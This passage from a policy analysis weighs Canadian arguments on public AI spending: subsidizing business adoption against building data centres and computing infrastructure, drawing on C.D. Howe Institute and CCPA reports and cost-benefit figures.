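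### Adoption, commercialization and the risk of a bad bet

C.D. Howe Institute economists Schwanen and Wyonch (2026) would put adoption ahead of infrastructure. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Reshaping Canada's Economy. Policy Must Catch Up*, they argue that research brings economic gains only when companies turn it into products and other firms use them. They recommend tax incentives, government purchases of Canadian AI, and practical advice for smaller firms. Otherwise, they warn, Canadian ideas may benefit foreign markets more than Canada's own. They also want wage insurance and retraining for workers who lose out, which could help those who are displaced move into productive jobs.

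Wyonch's case against relying on infrastructure is strong. Servers and the leading AI software come mostly from abroad, so public money spent on them adds less to Canada's GDP than spending with domestic suppliers would. Canada also has no prospect of matching American computing capacity. Five American technology companies made about US$342 billion in capital investments in 2025, while Ottawa's plan for domestic AI computing was worth C$2 billion over five years.

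The case for subsidizing adoption is weaker, and Wyonch acknowledges that AI's potential does not guarantee success. A subsidy could easily go to firms that would have adopted AI anyway, or encourage others to buy something they don't need. Among government agencies with no plans to use AI, 14.8% said earlier use had not met their expectations, compared with 1.5% of businesses without plans. Measures that remove a specific obstacle, such as unclear privacy law or a lack of trained staff, seem safer because they don't push AI on firms that have no use for it.

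Mertins-Kirkwood (2026) argues in *All in at the AI casino*, written for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, that Ottawa is gambling on a future that may never exist. He quotes the strategy's statement that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" and argues that the government would not need to ask for trust if the benefits were obvious. In his view, AI is already causing harm, and the country is risking jobs and the environment for gains that remain elusive.

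He is right that most of the gains have yet to appear. But the four business measures cost C$2.2 billion in total, less than 0.1% of one year's GDP. If the Bank's staff are right, AI will be adding about C$66 billion a year to GDP after ten years, at today's prices. If the measures raised that gain by only a thirtieth, they would add as much to GDP each year as they cost in total. They are therefore a fairly cheap gamble, although nobody has shown that they will raise the gain at all.

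Mertins-Kirkwood's objection is stronger against the data centres. Training and better data would still be useful if AI fell short of expectations, but a data centre would be worth much less if the expected customers never came. The data centres also cost more, and taxpayers could bear some of the losses if Ottawa shares the risk with private investors.
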